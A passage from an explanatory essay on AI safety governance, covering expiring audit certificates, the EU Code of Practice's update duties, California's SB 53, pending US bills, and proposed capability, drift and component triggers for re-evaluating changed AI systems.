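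The contests don't replace all of the specialists' work, because they measure how often people get past a model's safeguards, but not whether its answers would help a beginner in a laboratory. The tracker is only a few days old, and many living medical reviews also began well, so its change log a year from now will be better evidence of whether it stays current.

### Audits that expire

Brundage and co-authors want outside auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential information. An audit certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of those changed materially, the certificate would automatically lose its status or drop to a lower level until someone had reviewed the change. Readers would then know that a report was out of date, even if nobody had paid for a new one.

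The auditors would check different things at different speeds:

- **Once or twice a year**, they would examine things that change slowly, such as the company's management and safety culture.
- **After a particular event**, such as a release or a serious incident, they would review the decisions behind it.
- **Continuously**, software would watch for changes in how the API behaves.

This seems a sensible way to limit the work, because an expert doesn't have to repeat an interview about safety culture every time an engineer edits a filter.

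The proposal also has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. The first is about the best that evaluators do now, and Brundage and co-authors recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine the whole company. Auditors can't yet reach the top two levels. At the highest, they would be able to rule out serious deception by the company.

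To protect auditors' independence, developers would use standard contracts, and fees would never depend on the findings. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people who moved between a developer and an auditor would face a waiting period. A separate body would inspect the auditors, as one does for auditors of American public companies. Brundage and co-authors also wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards funding that doesn't come directly from the company under audit. Anthropic's contract with Accenture suggests that direct payment was still in use that autumn.

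Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. Those organisations would probably get more work if developers adopted it. This is a reason to want evidence from trials, though not to reject the proposal. There have been no trials of the two highest levels yet.

### The European duty to update

The most detailed duty to update is Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice. It requires a developer to update its Model Report when one of the triggers described earlier, such as a material change in a model's capabilities, undermines its case for the model's safety. If the developer made the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Otherwise it has a "reasonable" amount of time to finish.

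The code also requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A developer can skip an update if it hasn't changed the model since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through the process.

The six-month rule may do little to help people who keep using an old model. If a developer releases a better flagship every five months, the previous one may no longer be among its most capable models by the time a report is due. The other triggers still apply to the old model, but the developer has to notice the change and accept that it is material.

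The AI Office gets the full report, but the public gets a summary only where publishing one would help to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore have a current report while a company choosing a model has nothing new to read.

The code also makes outside evaluation cheaper and less risky. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories have to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless they offer a similarly safe model. They also promise not to retaliate against good-faith testers by suing them or cutting off their access, but they don't have to pay the evaluators' wages.

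Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were scheduled to begin on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed.

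### American laws and bills

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Unlike the EU's Model Report, this report is public from the start.

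But the law doesn't define "substantially modified". Unlike the EU's rules, it has no triggers for when the tests or uses change but the model doesn't. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brundage and co-authors warn against tying rules to one kind of computing, because developers increasingly get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

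California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose a change calls for a new evaluation that costs $200,000. A developer that cared only about money would skip the evaluation unless it thought the chance of paying the full fine was more than one in five. In practice, bad publicity could matter more than the fine.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to make it more like California's law. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

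There is no federal equivalent. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards. An article in Fortune (2026) supports the bill because it would create a market for independent verification, which could attract engineers and auditors who now have little reason to work outside the developers.
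- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be in much the same position as METR's team at Anthropic, but with the law behind them. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for about nine new versions at DeepSeek's pace.

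### Three triggers instead of "material change"

The European and Californian rules both depend on words like "material" and "substantially", which leave developers a lot of room to decide that a change doesn't count. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing them with three triggers that somebody could measure:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in what the model refuses to do, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
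| Drift | Answers to a large set of test questions move by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part of the system around the model, such as its standing instructions, safety filter or tools | Disclose the change within a fixed time |

Suppose a developer rewrites a chatbot's standing instructions to make it friendlier. The component trigger requires the developer to disclose the change. If the chatbot's answers to the test questions shift enough, the developer must also update the documentation. If the chatbot now explains how to make explosives when it used to refuse, the developer must repeat the full evaluation.

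The component trigger is probably the most useful addition, because current rules mostly apply to the model and can miss changes to the system around it. The trigger relies on the developer to disclose those changes, but outsiders can look for drift themselves.

The capability trigger is somewhat circular, because nobody knows whether a model's abilities have changed enough to require a full evaluation until someone has tested them. The developer would need to run a shorter set of tests after every change, and those tests could miss an ability that nobody thought to test for. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, so regulators would still have to decide how much change requires a full evaluation.

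### Cost, gaming and silence

Developers can reasonably object to the cost. If a company changes its system 100 times a year, a full $200,000 evaluation after each change would cost $20 million. Under the three triggers, perhaps 90 changes would need only a $100 disclosure, eight would need a $10,000 retest and two would need the full evaluation, for a total of $489,000. Abraham and Bucknall also point out that aviation, medicines and medical devices already have rules for disclosing and reassessing changes. AI systems may change far more often than those products, so the comparison supports requiring disclosure and reassessment more than it supports any particular deadline.

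A developer could also game a threshold by training its model to do well on the regulator's test questions while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or letting trusted outsiders use private ones, as Gray Swan does, but they accept that this would only reduce the problem.

A developer could also split a large change into small ones. If a five-point change in a score requires a new evaluation, six four-point changes could move the score by 24 points without requiring one. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last fully evaluated version instead of the one just before it.

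Chance can also make a model appear to have changed. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and a regulator sends it 400 such requests before an update and another 400 after it. Even if the update changed nothing, the two refusal rates would differ by at least two percentage points about a third of the time. With 10,000 requests each time, a gap that large would almost never occur. A sensitive threshold therefore needs a large test, which is affordable for automated questions but not for expert red-teaming.

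The most serious objection is that developers would declare fewer changes, or make fewer of them, as some app developers did when every update erased their rating. The three triggers reduce this risk by making most declarations little burden. They also make it riskier to leave a change undeclared, because outsiders can detect drift.

Detection depends on people being free to test models, though, and many developers' terms of service could discourage that. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want regulators to protect good-faith benchmarking for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, evaluators might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a fixed period. The condition on commercial aims could exclude companies like Gray Swan, which may be among the few that can afford to keep checking.
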